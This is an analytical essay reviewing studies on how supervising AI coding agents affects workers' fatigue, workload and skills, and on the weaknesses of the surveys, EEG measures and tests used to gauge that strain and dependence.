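Suppose an agent works alone for $R$ minutes and then needs $A$ minutes of its user's attention. The largest number of agents that one person can keep busy is

$$n = \frac{R + A}{A}$$

Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number one person can manage at once *fan-out*. If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 16 / 4 = 4 agents, and a person running four has no free time. If the person also needs one minute per visit to remember what the agent was doing, the fan-out falls to 17 / 5 = 3.4. Running three agents then keeps them busy for 15 of every 17 minutes. Real agents also don't need attention at evenly spaced times, so two questions will often arrive together.

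Agents that work alone for longer don't necessarily make supervision easier. If each agent works for an hour and returns a change that takes 20 minutes to check, the limit is also 80 / 20 = 4 agents. The person switches less often but has more to read each time.

Better tools can reduce the switching. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard that plans tasks, keeps notes on each session and shows which agent needs attention. In 20-minute coding sessions, the developers finished 63% more tasks per minute with the dashboard than without it, and reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. They also ran more agents at once, with an average peak of 3.25 instead of 2.31. Their sense of control did not rise significantly. The experiment left out the hardest step, reviewing and merging the code. At work, people might use the attention they save to run another agent, and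 end the day no less tired.

### The "brain fry" survey

The most widely quoted figure on tiredness from AI, 14%, comes from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Harvard Business Review*. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies in January 2026. About a quarter of marketing staff reported "brain fry", compared with 17% in software development and 5% in legal work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*.

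The 14% are the AI users who answered yes to a single question. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, they were asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessively using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Someone who spent one long evening rewriting a speech with a chatbot can say yes, and so can someone whose agents wear them out every day. Respondents also have to identify the cause of their fatigue, so an exhausted employee who blames the deadline will say no.

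The word "ever" also makes the result depend on how long people have used AI. If every user had a 2% chance of such an episode in any week, 15% of those who had used AI for eight weeks would have had at least one, compared with 65% of those who had used it for a year. The researchers describe early adopters and high performers as especially at risk, but some of these people may simply have used AI for longer.

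In the survey, workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight scored 14% higher on mental effort, 12% higher on mental fatigue and 19% higher on information overload, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). These percentages depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 2.5 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12%, but the same rise is 20% if the scale is numbered from 0 to 4.

Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text a language model wrote, and the example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. The result is therefore about how closely people have to watch an AI tool, and some people who delegate to agents will be in the low-oversight group.

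Everyone answered only once, so the fatigue may have come before the oversight. Employers also seem to matter, as fatigue scores were 28% lower among people who felt their organisation valued work-life balance, a larger difference than the 12% for oversight.

BCG sells advice on how to introduce AI, and an article that blames how companies introduce it helps create demand for that advice. The numbers may still be right, but researchers without this commercial interest should repeat the survey with a question about the past week.

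### Less burnout, the same fatigue

A more useful result that has had less attention is that workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. The researchers' explanation, as summarised by Search Engine Journal, is that burnout scales mostly measure emotional exhaustion, and people feel better when they lose dull work and gain interesting work. Close oversight strains attention and working memory, which a rewarding job doesn't protect.

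A strain score that averages burnout and fatigue can hide changes in both. Marta, the developer who maintains payment software, now has agents write the compliance reports she hated, and she spends her afternoons checking their changes to the payment code. Suppose her burnout falls from 3.2 to 2.7 while her fatigue rises from 2.4 to 2.9. Her average stays at 2.8, and her employer would wrongly conclude that agents had made no difference to her.

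The usual checks on a scale would not reveal that it mixes tiredness with burnout. Tired people are also more burned out on average, so the two kinds of items correlate, and a factor analysis may well combine them. That analysis describes differences between people, so it doesn't show how one person's tiredness and burnout scores will change when the work changes.

The survey, too, compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone's burnout fell while their fatigue rose. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same employees, asking a short question about fatigue at the end of each working day and surveying burnout monthly. The intervals differ because mental fatigue can be gone by morning, while burnout builds up over months. The daily answers would also show whether months of frequent fatigue lead to burnout.

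### Brain activity with an agent and with a chat assistant

A headset can record mental load while people work, without asking them anything. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, on 11 students with software development experience. Each student took part in two 20-minute sessions, making changes themselves with the help of a chat assistant in one and letting an agent make the changes in the other. One session was on their own project and the other on code they had never seen.

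As people hold more in working memory, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken. The researchers measured load in each two-second window as

$$\text{load} = \ln\frac{(\theta_{\text{front}}/\alpha_{\text{back}})_{\text{task}}}{(\theta_{\text{front}}/\alpha_{\text{back}})_{\text{rest}}}$$

so a value of 0 means the same as sitting still with open eyes. The medians were higher with the agent on both kinds of project:

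| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67 (6 people) | 0.94 (3 people) |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 (5 people) | 0.49 (6 people) |

Nobody used both tools on the same kind of project, so each row compares different people. The highest value comes from only three people, because the headset recorded no usable signal for two others.

Among the six people who used the chat assistant on their own project, load was 0.67 with the chat assistant and 0.49 with the agent. In the other group, who used the agent on their own project, load was 0.25 with the chat assistant and 0.94 with the agent. If the agent adds $a$ and working on one's own project adds $p$, then $a + p = 0.69$ and $a - p = -0.18$, which gives $a \approx 0.26$ and $p \approx 0.44$. On this rough estimate, the agent raised the ratio of theta to alpha by about 29%, and working on one's own project raised it by about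 54%. Schutz and colleagues describe the load values but do not test them statistically.

The difference between the tools was largest while participants wrote prompts (0.81 with the agent, 0.39 with the chat assistant) and while they looked at the running app (0.74 versus 0.45). It was small while they read the AI's output or the code. This pattern fits the account of supervision as specifying and checking, and is probably the study's most useful hint for anyone writing questionnaire items.

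The second measure was motivation. Some researchers take stronger activity at the left front of the brain than at the right as a sign that a person is drawn to a task. On their own projects, participants showed this pattern with the chat assistant (0.38) but were close to neutral with the agent (−0.04). Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy" and suggest that people lose interest in results when they no longer make the changes themselves.

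This marker is disputed. It varies between people even at rest, and the study used no resting baseline for it, so the gap may only reflect existing differences between three people and six others. The electrodes were dry, which makes the signal noisier, and the frontal pair was placed beside the usual positions. Someone working calmly could also produce a neutral value.

Even a definite rise in load would not be evidence of harm, since people also concentrate hard on things they enjoy. An EEG study of strain would have to keep recording after the task to measure how long people take to recover.

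### Hours of supervision and piles of reviews

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) estimates how much time supervision takes, based on the company's survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who use computers for most of their work. They reported spending 6.4 hours a week, or 37% of their time with AI, on what Glean calls "botsitting". This includes giving the AI background information, supervising its output, fixing errors, cleaning up and moving between tools.

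Some of this is ordinary work, since a person who delegates to a colleague also has to explain the background. Respondents also said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but it is unclear whether they had already subtracted the time they spent botsitting. If they had, the net gain is 11 hours, and if not, it is 4.6.

Glean sells software that gives AI tools access to a company's information. Its survey attributes much of the trouble to missing information, and reports that 50% of people whose tools lack that information feel worn out by AI, compared with 18% of others. The figures may be accurate, but they also help Glean sell its product, and respondents estimated their own hours.

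Computer records provide firmer evidence on one kind of supervision, the review of colleagues' code. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, management had set a target of doubling merged pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, and He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled.

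That figure seems to count every pull request, including those that no human looked at. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, as AI reviewers took over. Adjusting for this gives 3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89 / 1.5 ≈ 1.6, so each reviewer looked at roughly 60% more pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have protected themselves by looking less closely, so their strain could have stayed level while the demands grew. The logs don't measure strain, and nobody asked the reviewers how they felt.

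### What techno-overload items would pick up

Even a reviewer at that company who never uses agents could well agree with the techno-overload items, because colleagues' agents produce the extra code.

Strain is harder to measure in developers who delegate. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents said both. Someone in that half can truthfully disagree that technology gives them too much work, and so get a low overload score, even though each hour tires them more than before. This is because overload items measure the amount and pace of work, but not how hard each hour is. One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

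Ratings of how demanding each activity is come closer to measuring supervision load. People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a correlation of 0.34). But Wu and colleagues wrote these questions for one exploratory survey and did not validate them as a scale. They also asked how demanding an activity is but not how long it lasts, so an exhausting task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as an equally exhausting one that fills every afternoon.

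### Rating the workload of a single task

Human-factors researchers have a standard questionnaire for measuring this kind of strain, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, they also weight the six ratings by importance, but many researchers now take the plain average.

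The plain average can hide the same kind of shift as Marta's strain score. Suppose a developer rates an hour of writing code and an hour of supervising agents from 0 to 100, where higher always means worse:

| Dimension | Writing code | Supervising agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 15 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 55 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 40 |
| Effort | 75 | 50 |
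| Frustration | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

The average is the same, but supervising takes less effort, demands more thought and puts the developer under more time pressure. Leaving out physical demand, as *AgentStepper* (2026) did for people who debug software agents, changes the averages to 45 and 47. In that study, people with an interactive debugger reported a lower workload than those without one. The differences were largest for frustration and for how successful they felt, which a single average would not have shown.

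An experiment on steering a simulated swarm, *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), raises the same problem. When a robot helper took over detailed control, the average score on a 21-point scale fell from 11.87 to 9.66. The paper suggests that mental demand and effort may account for most of the drop, because both conditions had the same time limit and participants still had to watch the swarm.

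The index has two advantages over the overload items. Respondents don't have to decide whether technology is to blame, and researchers can give people the same task with and without agents, in random order, and compare the ratings. Like EEG, the index measures load, so a high score can come from an absorbing hour as well as a draining one. Researchers should use it alongside the daily fatigue question to see whether people are more tired at the end of days with heavy supervision.

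Researchers would also need to decide when a delegated task is over. When a person runs three agents at once, the tasks overlap, and a rating "after the task" also covers whatever else the person was doing. Researchers could instead ask for a rating at fixed times, say every 90 minutes, and have the software record how many agents were running. For an agent that works overnight, they would need two ratings, one after the developer writes the instructions and one after the developer reads the result in the morning.

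## Dependence that users do not report

Ratings of fatigue and mental demand rise only if people notice strain. Someone whose agents take over the hardest parts of the job may notice only that the job has become easier.

Ines, a hypothetical developer, maintains a wholesaler's invoicing software. In January, before her company introduces agents, she fills in a questionnaire and then spends an hour looking for ten bugs that a colleague has planted in a copy of the software. In December she repeats both, with ten new bugs of similar difficulty. She works without an agent both times.

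| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-complexity (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Exhaustion (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Job satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Planted faults found, out of 10 | 7 | 4 |

In January, a developer was worried about a tax module written in a language she only half knew. On a survey, she agreed that she didn't know enough about "this technology" to do her job well. By December, an agent was maintaining the module, and she disagreed with the same statement. Her answer was honest, because she took "this technology" to mean the agent, which she handled well. She was less tired and enjoyed her work more, but she had hardly read any of the module's code since the spring.

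Ines's employer would conclude that agents had helped her, and in some ways they have. A colleague who maintained his own difficult module by hand, and kept his skills, might still have a high techno-complexity score. If the company used the scale to decide who needed help, it would pick him rather than Ines. Dependence scales such as the LLM-D12 would probably miss her too.

She extrapolates from short experiments, mostly on people learning something new. None of the experiments tracked an experienced worker's unaided skill through a year of delegating to agents.

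### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how AI affects their work while they are using it. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

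Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, and they would have believed it took 80.

The developers' own reports of the time each task took contradicted their overall impression. Questionnaire writers could therefore ask about a particular task soon after it ends, instead of asking what AI does for people in general.

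The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used tools from the first half of 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study, and 4% less for newly recruited ones. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

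Later estimates are much higher but rest on weaker methods. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used the growth in code at Anthropic to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree.

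Developers who say today that agents make them faster may well be right. But the 2025 study is the only one METR knows of that compared people's estimates with measured times in the same group. Nobody knows how far people using current agents misjudge the benefit.

### Testing what people understand

Researchers can test people after a task to find out whether they learned anything from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

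The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The paper gives this gap as 17%, although 4.15 of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the other group ran into more errors and fixed them alone. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. They found the task easier, though, and both groups said they enjoyed it, so a strain scale would not have detected any harm.

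Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
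| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have asked better questions. But the groups in the first and fourth rows differed mainly in whether they asked about the code afterwards, and the effect of asking would be easy to test in an experiment. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, publicised the trial even though it sells a coding agent, so commercial interest doesn't explain the result.

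Users of a chat assistant still have to ask questions and apply the answers, and agents take over more of that work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the excerpts included in the questions.

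Agent users scored about 67% on average across the four types of question, and chatbot users about 84%. Agent users could pick out their own code from two pieces that do the same thing only 59% of the time, barely better than chance, while chatbot users did so 96% of the time. It isn't surprising that people fail to recognise code they did not write. The groups scored almost the same (74% and 75%) on questions about what would happen to the site if a piece of code changed. That knowledge may matter more for supervising an agent, so the overall gap could exaggerate the problem, although Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions were too easy.

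The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. In a statistical model of the results, agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The researchers had not assigned understanding at random, so the second figure may partly reflect differences in ability.

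Agent users did notice their poorer understanding when asked about it directly. Students' ratings of how well they understood their code correlated at nearly 0.6 with their test scores, explaining about a third of the variation. Some of that correlation comes from the difference between the groups, but people judge their general ability with AI much less accurately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies and found a correlation of only 0.055 between how much people think they know about AI and how they do on a test.

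A questionnaire could therefore detect some of Ines's loss with an item such as "I could explain the last change I approved without opening the code". But the students answered minutes after finishing, and Ines may be a poor judge of how well she understands code that an agent wrote in March.

AI can increase learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed some students to use any AI tool and forbade it to others. Those with AI learned more, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. They most often used it to have concepts explained, and they rated their enjoyment 11% higher. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people found the work easier with AI but learned less, so how easy or enjoyable people find their work is a poor guide to whether their skill is growing.

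All these tests are short and cover only what the researchers chose to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage logs have millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while experiments have outcomes for at most about a thousand people. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, avoids this problem by linking the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to supervised contests that ban AI. Two programmers can differ in skill even if their AI-assisted practice work is the same, and the contests appear to admit those who used AI alongside practice and exclude those who used it as a substitute. But people choose to enter such contests, and few employers have an equivalent.

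### Taking the agent away

Dependence should be easiest to see when the agent is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that did this, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve or skip.

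People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded everyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right. Weak participants could easily reach that minimum with the assistant's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group.

The second trial fixed this by testing people on easy fractions before anyone got help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them may explain the difference.

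People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while those who lost its help may have been out of practice or annoyed. A withdrawal test at work would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't show whether a developer was rusty or had lost the skill. Researchers could retest developers after a week of working by hand, and if Ines found seven faults again, she had only been rusty.

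They would also need to test more than one person or use more faults. Even if Ines had a constant 55% chance of finding each fault, her score would fall by three or more about 13% of the time. An average fall of one fault among 50 developers would be stronger evidence than her fall of three.

A METR study that began in August 2025 became an accidental withdrawal test. Developers submitted their own tasks and were randomly assigned to do some of them without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of their no-AI tasks. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

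That comparison shows why refusals are hard to interpret. People who take a car can usually still walk. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two, which is sensible for anyone with other things to do. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some refusals. The refusals show strong reliance, but METR did not test whether the developers could have done the work without AI.

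In the later survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some people named more than their whole wage. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people lose access for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to name their true price, and researchers could observe how those who lost access managed. However, an employer would have to accept the lost output, and the people most dependent on AI would be the least likely to volunteer.

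People who are supposed to work without AI may use it anyway, even in a short test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of them did, and in the second pilot about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

### Counting the steps a person skips

Tests interrupt work, so other researchers try to measure reliance from the work itself. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a task a person handed over to AI by comparing what the person did with what they would have done without it.

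Software first records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and groups them into steps such as "review the layout" or "run the tests". A language model picks out the steps that involved AI. For each of these, it writes the sequence of steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same point by hand. With $n$ as the number of steps the person took and $m$ as the number in the version without AI,

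$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{m - n}{m}$$

Suppose a developer takes 20 steps, four of them with AI, and the work in those four would have taken 16 steps by hand. Without AI, the task would have taken 16 + 16 = 32 steps, so the score is 12 / 32 = 0.375. The developer handed over about three eighths of the work, measured in steps.

To check the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four ($p$ = 0.018). Ratings on the NASA Task Load Index were almost the same in both groups (3.63 and 3.56). The share of code that came from AI was 15% with one hour and 5%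 with four, but with 40 people this difference could have been chance ($p$ = 0.072). The study doesn't directly test whether the offloading score is a better measure than the share of code from AI.

Participants also answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Across all 40, the correlation between offloading and correct answers was −0.145, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. It became −0.44 after Padmakumar and colleagues excluded 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code well, but removing people who don't fit a trend is bound to strengthen it. Five of the 11 said they had used AI to build features they could not have built alone, and one described planning back and forth with it. They may have been learning as they went, but a new sample would have to confirm this.

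The score may not distinguish well between people who delegate whole tasks. A developer who writes an instruction in five steps and leaves the agent to do overnight what would have taken 250 steps scores 0.98. Nearly everyone who works this way would score close to 1, however well they understood the agent's work. The score also weights a minute of hard thought the same as a minute of scrolling if each counts as one step.

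The most important limitation for Ines is that the score measures reliance, not dependence. Because the comparison is with an average person, she would get the same score as a colleague who works the same way but could maintain the tax module by hand. Recording every keystroke and screen is also more intrusive than the evening activity logs that employers already have.

### Asking about habits

Researchers can avoid this surveillance by asking people how they use AI rather than how they feel about it. In *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a scale that covers four kinds of use: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative (reliance through peers). Verí reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for the scale, and samples of 800, 730 and 1,173 responses.

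Thoughtless use comes closest to what the experiments found harmful. In a later survey of Chinese undergraduates, reported by PsyPost, thoughtless use included copying a problem's wording into the AI to get an answer. Most agent users in the website study also pasted in the task description, and on average they understood their code less well than those who wrote more technical instructions. People can notice this habit in themselves more easily than they can notice a skill fading.

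The Chinese survey also included the statement that "generative AI is more capable than I am" at learning and solving problems. That may now be true, so agreeing with it is a poor sign of thoughtlessness. People may also overstate how carefully they check the AI's work, because they are supposed to check it.

The categories seem to depend on the task. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents a scale that separates deliberate use from critical evaluation of the output, much as Hou and colleagues separate reflective from cautious use. But it adds a category for surface work such as polishing and rephrasing, and has none for collaboration. A scale for agents would need its own categories, such as one for people who approve every request without reading it.

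### When reliance on a good tool does harm

Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly, because calculators are reliable and always within reach, and the time saved goes to harder problems. Shen and Tamkin similarly note that accounting software freed accountants from raw calculation to work on bookkeeping and tax strategy. A student in the website study asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the site. Balepur and colleagues accept that a working result may be enough for a personal project.

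This is a good objection to treating every lost skill as an injury. Ines's December score would not be a loss if nobody ever needed her to find faults by hand. Whether it is a loss depends on what happens when the agent is unavailable or wrong, and on what she is responsible for.

*Outages* are the most obvious danger but may be the smallest. Suppose agents are unavailable for 20 of Ines's working hours a year. She would get half as much done in those hours with her January skills and nothing done with her December skills. The difference is ten hours of work a year, which agents might save her in a week or two. The loss would matter more if the agent failed on the day invoices must go out, or if a customer's data were too confidential to share with the agent.

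*Undetected errors* are more serious, because nobody knows when to step in. Suppose agents make 400 changes a year to Ines's software and 12 are faulty. If she catches two thirds of the faults, four reach customers. If a better agent halves the faults to six but she catches only a third, four still reach customers, because her lost skill has cancelled out the improvement. She may also look less closely, since people tend to accept the output of systems that seem competent even when it conflicts with their own knowledge (*Why Johnny Can't Think*, 2026). This argument is much weaker if other agents catch the faults more reliably than she ever did.

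*Responsibility without understanding* can be a harm even when the code works. The Danish developer who worried about standing behind an AI's solution was aware of the problem. Ines approves tax changes without that worry, so her answers to a questionnaire on accountability would not reveal a problem. If an auditor asks why the software rounds an amount in a particular way, she can only pass on the agent's explanation, though she is still answerable for the rounding.

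*Lost bargaining power* affects her position more than her work. If most of what she offers is skill with an agent, her employer can more easily replace her with someone cheaper who uses the same one, and the agent's maker can raise its price. She may also fail a job interview that bans AI. These studies don't measure wages or bargaining, so there isn't much evidence for this argument yet. The argument would also be weaker if every developer lost the same skills, because employers would probably stop asking for them.

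People who accept the calculator comparison and people who reject it could agree that Ines needs some skills to supervise agents, but disagree about which. The more important skills may be limiting what an agent can access, recognising when its plan no longer fits, and restoring a working version of the software, so asking her to find planted faults by hand may be the wrong test. Verí found no validated test of all these skills. Such a test could give developers an agent that has started to go wrong, and record how long they take to stop it and whether they can repair the damage.
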